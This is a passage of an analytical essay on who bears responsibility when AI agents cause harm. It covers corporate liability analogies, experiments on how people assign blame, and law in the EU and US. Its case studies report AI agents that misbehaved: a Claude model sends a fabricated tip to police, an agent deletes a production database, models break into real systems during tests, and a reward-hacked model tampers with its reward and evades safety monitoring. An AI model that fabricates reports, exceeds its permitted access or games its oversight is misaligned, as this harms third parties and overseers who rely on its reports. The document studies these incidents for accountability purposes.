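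On this reasoning, the parent becomes liable without reducing the subsidiary's liability. Suppose a parent refuses to pay for a treatment plant, so its subsidiary can only pollute the river or close the mine. The subsidiary's managers may deserve less blame than managers who had the money and didn't spend it. But the subsidiary still owes the villagers compensation, because negligence law generally holds it to the standard of a reasonable mine operator, whatever its budget. The parent may owe them compensation too, but under joint and several liability this doesn't reduce what the subsidiary owes.

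Criminal law sometimes limits a parent company's responsibility more sharply. Under the offence of failing to prevent fraud, a large parent can be guilty if its subsidiary commits a fraud to benefit the parent, but not if the fraud is unrelated to the parent. The American score depends more on what the parent's own managers did. When a court convicts a company with 5,000 employees of a crime in a subsidiary with 200, the company's score rises by 3 points if only the subsidiary's managers condoned the crime, and by 5 if the company's own top managers did.

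The developer of an AI agent often has more control than a parent company, since it may choose the agent's tools, train its dispositions and monitor its work. By analogy with *Vedanta*, these activities would give the developer duties of its own without excusing the agent. A drawback of such duties is that a parent company worried about being sued may supervise its subsidiary less. A developer has less to gain from doing this, because it made the agent and can't claim to be a mere shareholder.

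### Are companies and AI agents alike?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent and can be responsible for what it does. Dai reports that they define an agent as a system that represents how things are, has goals for how things should be, and can process both to act when the two don't match. A simple robot meets this definition, and so does a bank if its records and procedures lead it to act on its goals.

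A group's view can differ from the views of most of its members. Suppose three bank officers must report a withdrawal if it is unusual and has no good explanation.

| | Unusual? | Unexplained? | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second officer | Yes | No | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officers vote on the two reasons and follow the result, the bank reports the withdrawal, although two of the three think it shouldn't. The bank's decision therefore depends on its procedure as well as on its members' opinions. The role of procedure also counts against determining what the bank knows by adding up what its employees know. On List and Pettit's definition, a fact that one teller knows but that no procedure could bring into a decision is hardly something the bank believes.

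To be responsible, a group must also meet the three conditions of choice, judgment and control that Dai applies to AI. Control is the hardest to meet because a group acts only through its members, who have wills of their own. List and Pettit compare the group to boiling water that cracks a sealed flask. A single molecule breaks the glass, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a bank can control whether it files reports by training and checking its staff so that one teller or another will file them.

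In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extends the comparison to machines. Companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, can do great harm, and can create responsibility gaps. He tentatively concludes that AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible agents with limited rights and legal personality. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes uses only if the systems can function as moral agents or if someone else has agreed to take on the liability.

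But companies have several features that make it practical to hold them responsible, and today's AI agents lack them.

Companies can pay fines and compensate victims from their own assets, but an AI agent normally owns nothing. A legislature could require each agent to have insurance or a compensation fund, but people would have to provide the money, and paying it out would not necessarily affect the agent.

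Companies also have members who feel the effects of a penalty. A fine costs the shareholders money, and they may replace the managers. Courts can punish guilty employees as well. An AI agent has no members, and Dai doubts there is any real way to hold it responsible. Retraining may improve its behaviour, but developers also retrain models that have done nothing wrong.

Dai adds that a language model could at most be responsible for individual pieces of text, not for broader patterns of harm. The Bank of New England's crime was a pattern of 31 failures, which the law could attribute to one organisation with lasting policies and records. If 31 runs of an AI agent each fail to file one report, with no memory of the others, it is much more natural to attribute the pattern to whoever trained and deployed the agent.

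Legal personality lets a company keep the same identity as its staff and structure change. Under the American guidelines, a company that reorganises as a new legal entity keeps its record of past offences, but one that buys only another company's physical assets doesn't inherit the seller's record. No comparable rule exists for AI agents. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model at once, retrain some and delete the rest, and a court that wanted to punish the agent would first have to decide which copy had committed the offence.

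## A human overseer with fewer choices: experiments on judged responsibility

Jurors, customers and people who supervise AI systems judge responsibility for a harm without a formal theory. Psychologists have tested how these judgments change when a person has fewer options or an AI system has more freedom to choose its methods.

### Six actions or one

In the experiment behind *Don't blame me*, 274 people supervised a delivery drone that flew itself. Each watched ten 40-second videos from the drone's camera, along with readings such as wind speed and battery level. Near the end of each video the drone got into trouble, for instance because its camera failed. Ten seconds later, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing at once. One group could select all six. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out some actions as unsafe,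 leaving four, two or one.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure more fully. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never removed it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and with similar statements about the system and its developer. They also rated whether they had caused the crash, could have prevented it and could have foreseen it.

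People with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than any other group, and felt that they had done less to cause it and had known less about it. People who had a choice divided responsibility between themselves, the AI and its developer, while those with a single action gave themselves less without giving the developer more. Their ratings of the AI differed slightly from those of the six-action group, although the paper's abstract describes them as unchanged.

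The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. This looks like a threshold, since adding a second option mattered but adding four more did not. In the first nine flights, though, the extra options were always wrong, so the experiment varied the number of options but not their quality. Faas and colleagues also chose the sample size to detect medium-sized differences, so they could easily have missed small ones.

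A lack of choice may not fully explain the result. The people with one action had repeatedly saved the drone by following the AI, so the final crash looked like the AI's mistake. The other groups had made more mistakes of their own and could see the crash as another. Adding a group that received one recommendation from the AI but could still select any of the six actions would help separate the effect of limited choice from the effect of past success.

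### Choices in appearance only

If people with two options feel as responsible as people with six, a designer could add a useless second option just to make an overseer feel responsible. *Don't blame me* calls such options "pseudo-choices" and argues that they should not satisfy laws like the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An overseer with only pseudo-choices can become a scapegoat for harms that nobody in that position could have prevented. Even participants who were offered only one action could reject it and do nothing, but that would not have saved the drone. Across all groups, participants rejected every action they were offered in under 2% of decisions.

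In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so nobody had a meaningful choice. Participants with several useless options still felt more responsible than those with one. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. The appearance of a choice was apparently enough to make them feel more responsible, which makes the worry about pseudo-choices more serious, since we can't count on overseers to notice them.

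The office agent has a pseudo-choice if it can ask about a file but the mail filter discards every question. The developer shouldn't be able to cite the agent's ability to ask as proof that it had an alternative.

*Don't blame me* also says it would be unreasonable to hold overseers responsible if the AI left them one suitable action and one unsuitable one. This is too strong, because these overseers can still deserve blame for choosing an action they know will crash the drone, even though they can't correct the AI's mistakes.

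### The same act by a person and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with participants from Britain and the United States. In the first, 50 people read about a user, Henry Brown, who asks an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 80 for causing the losses and 78 for blame, and rated Brown 42 for causing them and 45 for blame.

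The second study, with about 160 people, varied the AI's freedom. Brown either told the AI to hack the bank, asked it only for money, or mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign. In the last case, the AI then decided to seek money and influence for itself. In the third study, another 160 people read stories with the roles swapped, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table compares average ratings for the same act by a person and by an AI.

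| Act | Cause: person | Cause: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to hack the bank | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank as instructed | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only for money | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack the bank to get money | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

The person's ratings are higher in every row. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants also considered him more of a cause than the AI that carried it out. In earlier research on pairs of people, the one who carried out the act usually got the higher rating. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has less freedom than a person to disobey. This would explain why acting on an explicit instruction lowers the AI's blame by 27 points and the person's by only 7. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because in the swapped story the instruction comes from an AI, which nobody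 has a duty to obey.

Less freedom can't be the whole explanation. In the last row, both the person and the AI decide for themselves to hack, and the person still gets 20 points more blame, half the gap for hacking under instruction. Some participants may have doubted that an AI is a moral agent, or seen little point in blaming one.

Letting the AI choose its goal as well as its method made no significant difference. Its ratings were 78 for causation and 73 for blame, almost the same as when Brown had asked it for money. As with the drone, the ratings apparently stopped changing after the first increase in freedom.

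### Adding the developer

Carro and Lagnado's fourth study added the AI's developer to two of the stories. In one story, Brown orders the hacking. The developer has learned from tests that the AI can suggest attacks on banks, but releases it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave Brown 88 for blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In the other, Brown asks only for money, then goes shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised. The developer has not tested the AI properly. Participants gave the developer 82 for blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. Their ratings for causation were 82, 73 and 38, in the same order.

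Although the law treats recklessness as more serious than negligence, participants blamed the developer about equally in both stories. However, the stories also differed in what Brown did.

Adding the developer to the story in which Brown asks only for money lowered his blame rating from 50 in the second study to 36, and his causal rating from 51 to 38. Carro and Lagnado report that the AI's ratings were unaffected. That conclusion is uncertain because the AI's blame rating also fell, from 74 to 68, and the analysis did not find that Brown's ratings fell significantly more than the AI's.

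The stories differed in other ways too. The fourth study left out Brown's political campaign, which the second had mentioned. His blame was already down to 45 in the first study, which didn't mention the campaign either. But leaving the AI unsupervised should have raised his blame in the fourth study, so the developer's real effect may be larger than the measured one.

If the effect is real, it may be an instance of the pie fallacy, with the developer taking some of Brown's share of the blame. A more charitable explanation is that participants thought anticipating the hacking was the developer's job, and so blamed Brown less because they expected him to know less. Their ratings of how well he could have foreseen the harm also fell, from 42 to 25.

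### Expectations and knowledge

Knowledge seems to affect judgments of causation as well as blame. Suppose Ann runs a heater in the office every day. Ben, who hardly ever uses one, switches on a second heater, and together they blow a fuse. As in the experiments that Beckers cites, people tend to single out the agent who acted unusually, in this case Ben. Kirfel and Lagnado (2019), in *I know what you did last summer (and how often)*, argue that people really do this because of what each agent knows. Ben could expect Ann's heater to be on, but she had no reason to expect his. Similarly, people who say that a developer caused a hack may partly mean that the developer should have seen it coming.

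In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied expectations in a simulated car. Jane and an AI share the driving on her way to work. She knows which roads are closed, and the AI knows where traffic is congested. At some point the AI asks who should drive the rest of the way, and Jane decides. Fifty participants watched 16 trips, none of which got Jane to work on time, and rated each driver's responsibility.

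The trips came in pairs that differed only in whether the opposite decision would have got them there on time. Jane's responsibility rating was about 6 points higher on average when the opposite decision would have worked, though the margin of error included zero. The model that best predicted her average ratings used both whether that decision would have worked and how promising it had looked beforehand. The best model for the AI's ratings used only how long the AI had driven.

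This suggests that people judge a person partly by the alternatives available and an AI by what it did. If so, people might not blame an AI agent less when its options are removed. But the AI's ratings hardly varied between trips, and Tsirtsis and colleagues did not vary its options. Carro and Lagnado's participants, though, blamed the AI less when it was following an instruction. A more direct test would describe the office agent's deletion of the client records to two groups and tell only one group that the developer had removed the function for asking.

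Averages can also hide differences in how people judge. The simple model based on how long Jane drove best fitted 21 of the 50 participants, while the model that best predicted the average judgments best fitted only 3.

### What a rating of 50 means

A participant who gives a rating near the middle of a scale might think that someone was partly a cause, or might be unsure whether that person was a cause at all. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment*, reanalysed data from four earlier studies and found that most ratings were close to a plain yes or no, but some were in between. In a new experiment, people gave more intermediate ratings when they were less confident.

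A second experiment showed that confidence wasn't the only reason. It varied how many businesses dumped waste and how many it took to contaminate the site. With more businesses involved, people rated each one as less of a cause. According to Illari and colleagues, this did not affect participants' confidence, and some were 100% confident that a business was a weak cause. They use this against Baron and colleagues' suggestion that graded ratings may express only degrees of belief.

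So people do seem to think of causation as coming in degrees, at least sometimes. We can't use a survey to settle whether they are right, which is the question from the river case. An intermediate rating also doesn't necessarily express a degree, especially if it is an average. When Brown only mentioned his campaign, his average blame rating was 49, with a standard deviation of 35. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have had a standard deviation of about 29, so the actual answers must have leaned towards the ends of the scale. Many people probably thought that Brown deserved little or no blame and many others that he deserved a lot, so it would be a mistake to report that people find him half to blame.

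### From judged blame to deserved blame

Some participants may take "responsible" to mean causally responsible, while others may take it to mean morally responsible. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, discuss a Kentucky council candidate who tied with his opponent after telling his wife that one vote wouldn't matter. Her vote would have won him the seat, but he didn't blame her.

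The statement about the drone allows the same two readings. *Don't blame me* infers from participants' ratings of the AI that they treated it as a moral agent. But people say that a storm was responsible for a crash, so the participants may have meant only that the AI helped to cause the outcome. A question about blame would better test whether they treated the AI as a moral agent.

People's judgments of blame can be wrong even when the question is clear. In Carro and Lagnado's fifth study, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown made the same request as in the first study, and describing the software in more detail doesn't make him less blameworthy, but his blame rating fell from 45 to 28.

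Philosophers rely on intuitions too, for example when Beckers rejects a theory because it excuses both assassins. This is a good reason to run experiments, which can show whether an intuition is widely shared and whether it survives a change of wording, though a widely shared intuition can still be wrong. Carro and Lagnado point out that courts often rely on common sense about causation, so these results may help predict how a jury would judge Brown. A juror who wants to blame him for talking about his campaign should still be able to say what he did wrong.

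## A false police tip from Claude: the three grounds applied to an incident of 2026

The hacking in Carro and Lagnado's stories was fictional, but in 2026 AI agents did real things that their developers had not intended. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, one of which is submitting sensitive forms on real websites. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of these pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip, in which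 Claude wrote that it might have information, that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and that the police should contact it if this was relevant. Claude had seen nobody, and the page didn't describe a suspect.

The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic shut down the automated test, added a validation step to future tests, and turned off internet access for all internal testing until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably caught such behaviour.

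### What each party contributed

Several things helped cause the false tip, and one helped keep it hidden.

| Contribution | Who controlled it | What it helped cause |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and submitting the tip | Claude | The false tip |
| Choosing real pages at random and not ruling out forms | The test's designers | The false tip |
| Live internet access | Anthropic | The tip's arrival at a real police site |
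| Late detection | Anthropic | 72 of the 81 days in which the police didn't know |

The submission and the internet access are clearly causes under the necessary-element test. It is less certain whether the instructions are. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but Anthropic admitted, according to ABC News, that they "did not rule out form submissions". This omission is a cause only if Claude would have obeyed a ban on submitting forms. It probably would have, but Fortune reports another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic could find out by running Claude many times on an offline copy of the police page, with and without a ban.

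Late detection can't have caused the tip, because Claude had already sent it. But it meant the police had a false statement in their records for weeks without knowing it, and the test apparently kept running in the meantime. If the tip hadn't gone to spam, a detective could have spent some of those weeks looking for a suspect who didn't exist. Anthropic says the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact", but in this case that was partly luck, and it doesn't make the test any better designed.

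The number of transcripts Anthropic's tests produce helps explain the delay. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published before it found the tip, Anthropic says that it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but generally had automated systems review only a sample afterwards. When it searched for other incidents that summer, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). But a company that can't watch everything its agents do has a stronger reason not to send them to random websites with permission to fill in forms.

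The designers also knew that Claude might do harm on real sites, as their list of forbidden actions shows. They may not have thought of a murder investigation, but they could have foreseen that some forms on randomly chosen pages would go to people who took the answers seriously.

### Whether Claude could have stopped

Claude had many alternatives because it chose its own example task. It could have looked something up on the page, filled in the form without sending it, or done nothing. Not sending the tip would apparently have left Claude with one fewer example, whereas the office agent faced failed uploads if it left the folder alone.

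Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This explanation fits the tip poorly, because no restriction blocked the task and Claude could have completed it without lying.

It fits another incident much better. In April, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the agent decided on its own to fix the problem and deleted a storage volume that held the company's production database. This is close to the office case, except that the agent's original task didn't require it to free up space. It could presumably have reported the problem and stopped.

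Claude's instructions may have made it unlikely to take an alternative, even though one was available. When an agent has to perform a task on a page with a form, filling in the form is the obvious thing to do, and a list of forbidden actions can suggest that everything else is allowed. A person with the same instructions would still have seen that inventing evidence about a murder was wrong, and might have counted it as "destructive".

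Training can also make stopping unlikely. Anthropic tested this by further training a large model on 80 environments that the company knew allowed models to earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring to succeed at its tasks. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

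This comparison lets us identify a trained disposition because the two versions differ only in the additional training. It shows that a developer can make an agent much less willing to stop without removing any of its options. But it doesn't show that this happened to Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment used a different model, deliberately concentrated the flawed environments, and tested for hacking and cheating rather than careless form-filling. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. Haiku 4.5 had come out the previous October, before the repairs, but nobody has traced the tip to a flawed environment.

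If such a disposition did play a part, it might lower Claude's blame but not Anthropic's.

### What Claude was trying to do

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that Claude was apparently only producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". Anthropic adds that its view of these cases may change with further analysis.

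To test this, suppose the police were certain to ignore the tip. If Claude would have sent it anyway, misleading them was not its aim. Claude did, however, invent the sighting as a means of completing the example, because it needed something to write in the form. Any false belief among the police would have been a by-product.

It isn't clear from the text of the tip whether this is right. Claude asked the police to contact it but left the name and contact fields empty, which looks more like filler than a serious attempt to deceive. But Claude had been told not to enter personal data, so the empty fields may show only that it followed instructions. Claude also made the tip more believable by using the real street name, when it could have written "this is a test". It could have included the street name either to make an example realistic or to deceive the police.

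The press accounts quote the tip but none of the reasoning that led to it. That reasoning would be better evidence, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acts. Anthropic is also judging its own product. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a group that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but told reporters that it showed the need for independent verification.

Even if Claude didn't aim to deceive anyone, the lack of that aim would be little excuse for a person who did the same thing. In Pennsylvania, it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that you have none. The crime doesn't require any further goal, such as getting someone arrested. Someone who invented a sighting to try out the form could therefore be guilty, although a prosecutor might not pursue the case.

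It is harder to establish whether Claude realized that the form was real and that a detective might read it. The question matters because of four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. The Decoder reports that Anthropic at first blamed operational errors and not the models' values. By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed the models for recklessness and for motivated reasoning, because they may have explained away signs that the systems were real.

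Anthropic then edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so a mistaken belief wasn't the whole explanation. The models never tried to hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop the task.

A similar experiment could help identify Claude's fault in the police tip. If Claude no longer submitted the form when told that detectives read every tip, it had probably failed to consider who would receive it originally, which resembles negligence. If it still submitted the form, that would be closer to recklessness. On the current evidence, it seems unlikely that Claude deliberately tried to mislead the police, but we can't yet tell which of these weaker faults better describes what it did.

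### A breach in Australia

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tougher AI rules.

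One agent entered a system without permission and the other used a public form for a purpose it wasn't meant for, but both authorities complained about the company. The Philadelphia police also said that "technology companies" had to stop their systems from submitting false information. Carro and Lagnado's participants often gave the AI a large share of the blame, but a government has little reason to do so, because it can't fine an agent or make it appear before a committee.

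The companies answered for what had happened, but they presented it mainly as misbehaviour by their agents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by 16 October. Brinsa objects that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it got the power to cause harm. This is a fair criticism of a company that says nothing more, but Anthropic also described the gap in its instructions and changed its tests.

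The delays are a separate fault in both cases, and an agent can't be blamed for its developer's slowness in reading the transcript. If Kiener is right that people must answer for harms they helped cause, even when they took all reasonable care, they must also find out about those harms reasonably soon.

### Who can be liable

An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, started from this in a 2025 discussion paper on AI. It was concerned that an autonomous system might cause harm for which no person or company was liable. It noted that causation is hard to prove when many parties contribute to a system, and that a guilty state of mind is hard to prove when its behaviour surprised everyone.

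The false tip shows how such a gap can arise in criminal law. Claude did what the Pennsylvania offence describes, but it isn't a person. The test's designers are people, but nothing suggests that any of them knew about the tip when Claude sent it. Combining what Anthropic's employees knew, as the court did with the Bank of New England's employees, wouldn't show that the company knew, because no employee had any part of the relevant knowledge. Nobody is guilty of making a false report, although the designers may have been careless.

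Compensation is easier to obtain, because it often doesn't depend on a guilty mind. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely.

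The directive suits the office case in some ways. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that its agent was safe when first sold if an update under its control later made the agent defective. Removing the function for asking could be such an update. The manufacturer's liability also isn't reduced when someone else helped cause the damage, so the directive avoids the pie fallacy, at least towards the victim.

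But it covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The client records wouldn't qualify. If the agent had deleted someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim. The false tip would give nobody a claim even in Europe, since it caused none of these harms.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bringing fault-based claims by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because there was no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules.

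In the United States, they depend mostly on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, seems to be taking a similar approach. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. ABC News also mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over agents that allegedly gained access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

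Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, concludes that the law has no clear answer. That is true of whether the developer, deployer or user is liable, and of how much care each owes, but the agent itself clearly won't pay. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that cases where delegation turns into a loss of control are harder.

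Negligence may not be enough in these harder cases. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. If a company took reasonable care, its agent's victim gets nothing under negligence. Strict liability doesn't require fault, so the company would have to pay, and it is usually better able than the victim to insure against the loss. Payment also wouldn't depend on any judgment about the agent's options or aims.

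### Making the agent a legal person

Another response is to give some AI systems legal personality. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Many experts objected, and by 2020 the Parliament considered legal personality unnecessary. The Law Commission's paper raises it as a radical option for discussion but does not recommend it. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against granting it.

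Legal personality would not give an agent any money, and it could protect the developer from claims. Suppose Anthropic could register each agent as a separate legal person with $100 in its account. The victim of a million-dollar accident could sue the agent and collect at most $100, while Anthropic argued that it was not a party to the dispute.

The best case for legal personality is probably an agent that has no owner. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that company liability works when a company is behind the agent but doesn't cover other agents, and calls for an "AI credit system". An agent without an owner might pay for its own computing power with money it had earned, so a victim would have something to claim. Even then, someone released the agent and someone rents it the computers. A court should look at what these people did before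 it concludes that only the agent can be held responsible.

### Retraining, limiting or changing the task

Even if the law ignores how blameworthy an agent is, its developer still has to decide what to do with it. The evidence used to judge the agent's degree of blame is useful for that decision.

Suppose we run two models 100 times each on an offline copy of the police page. In some runs, we add a reason not to send a false tip. The numbers are invented.

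| What we tell the model | False tips from model A | False tips from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 80 | 80 |
| Detectives read every tip | 15 | 75 |
| A false tip could get an innocent person arrested | 0 | 70 |

With no extra information, the models behave identically, and each could have sent the tip in July. But model A responds strongly to reasons, while model B hardly does. Coates and Swenson use this difference to explain degrees of blame. It also means that the developer should mainly give model A clearer instructions, but should retrain model B and keep it off real websites until it improves.

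The distinction matters because each remedy has drawbacks. A model trained never to submit tips couldn't help someone who has real information about a murder and wants help with the form. Changing the test's instructions takes little effort, but it doesn't help with tasks that other people write. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of Anthropic's report (2026), clearer limits might have avoided some of the failures, but ambiguous tasks are part of everyday use, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers that block harmful actions.

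Anthropic has used all three remedies. It is changing its training, it has moved some tests offline, and it has cut off live internet access in internal evaluations. It also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the report. That result is encouraging but not surprising, because Anthropic already knew which cases the tools had to catch.

Cutting off access for every model is a sensible first step because it requires no judgment about any particular one. A graded judgment becomes useful when Anthropic decides which models should get their access back, and for which tasks. The test results would have to be reliable, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would on a real site, or worse if it concludes that nobody will read what it writes.

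These scores wouldn't show whether a model deserves blame, or how much. Model B might even be the less blameworthy of the two if its training had left it unable to understand why false tips are harmful.
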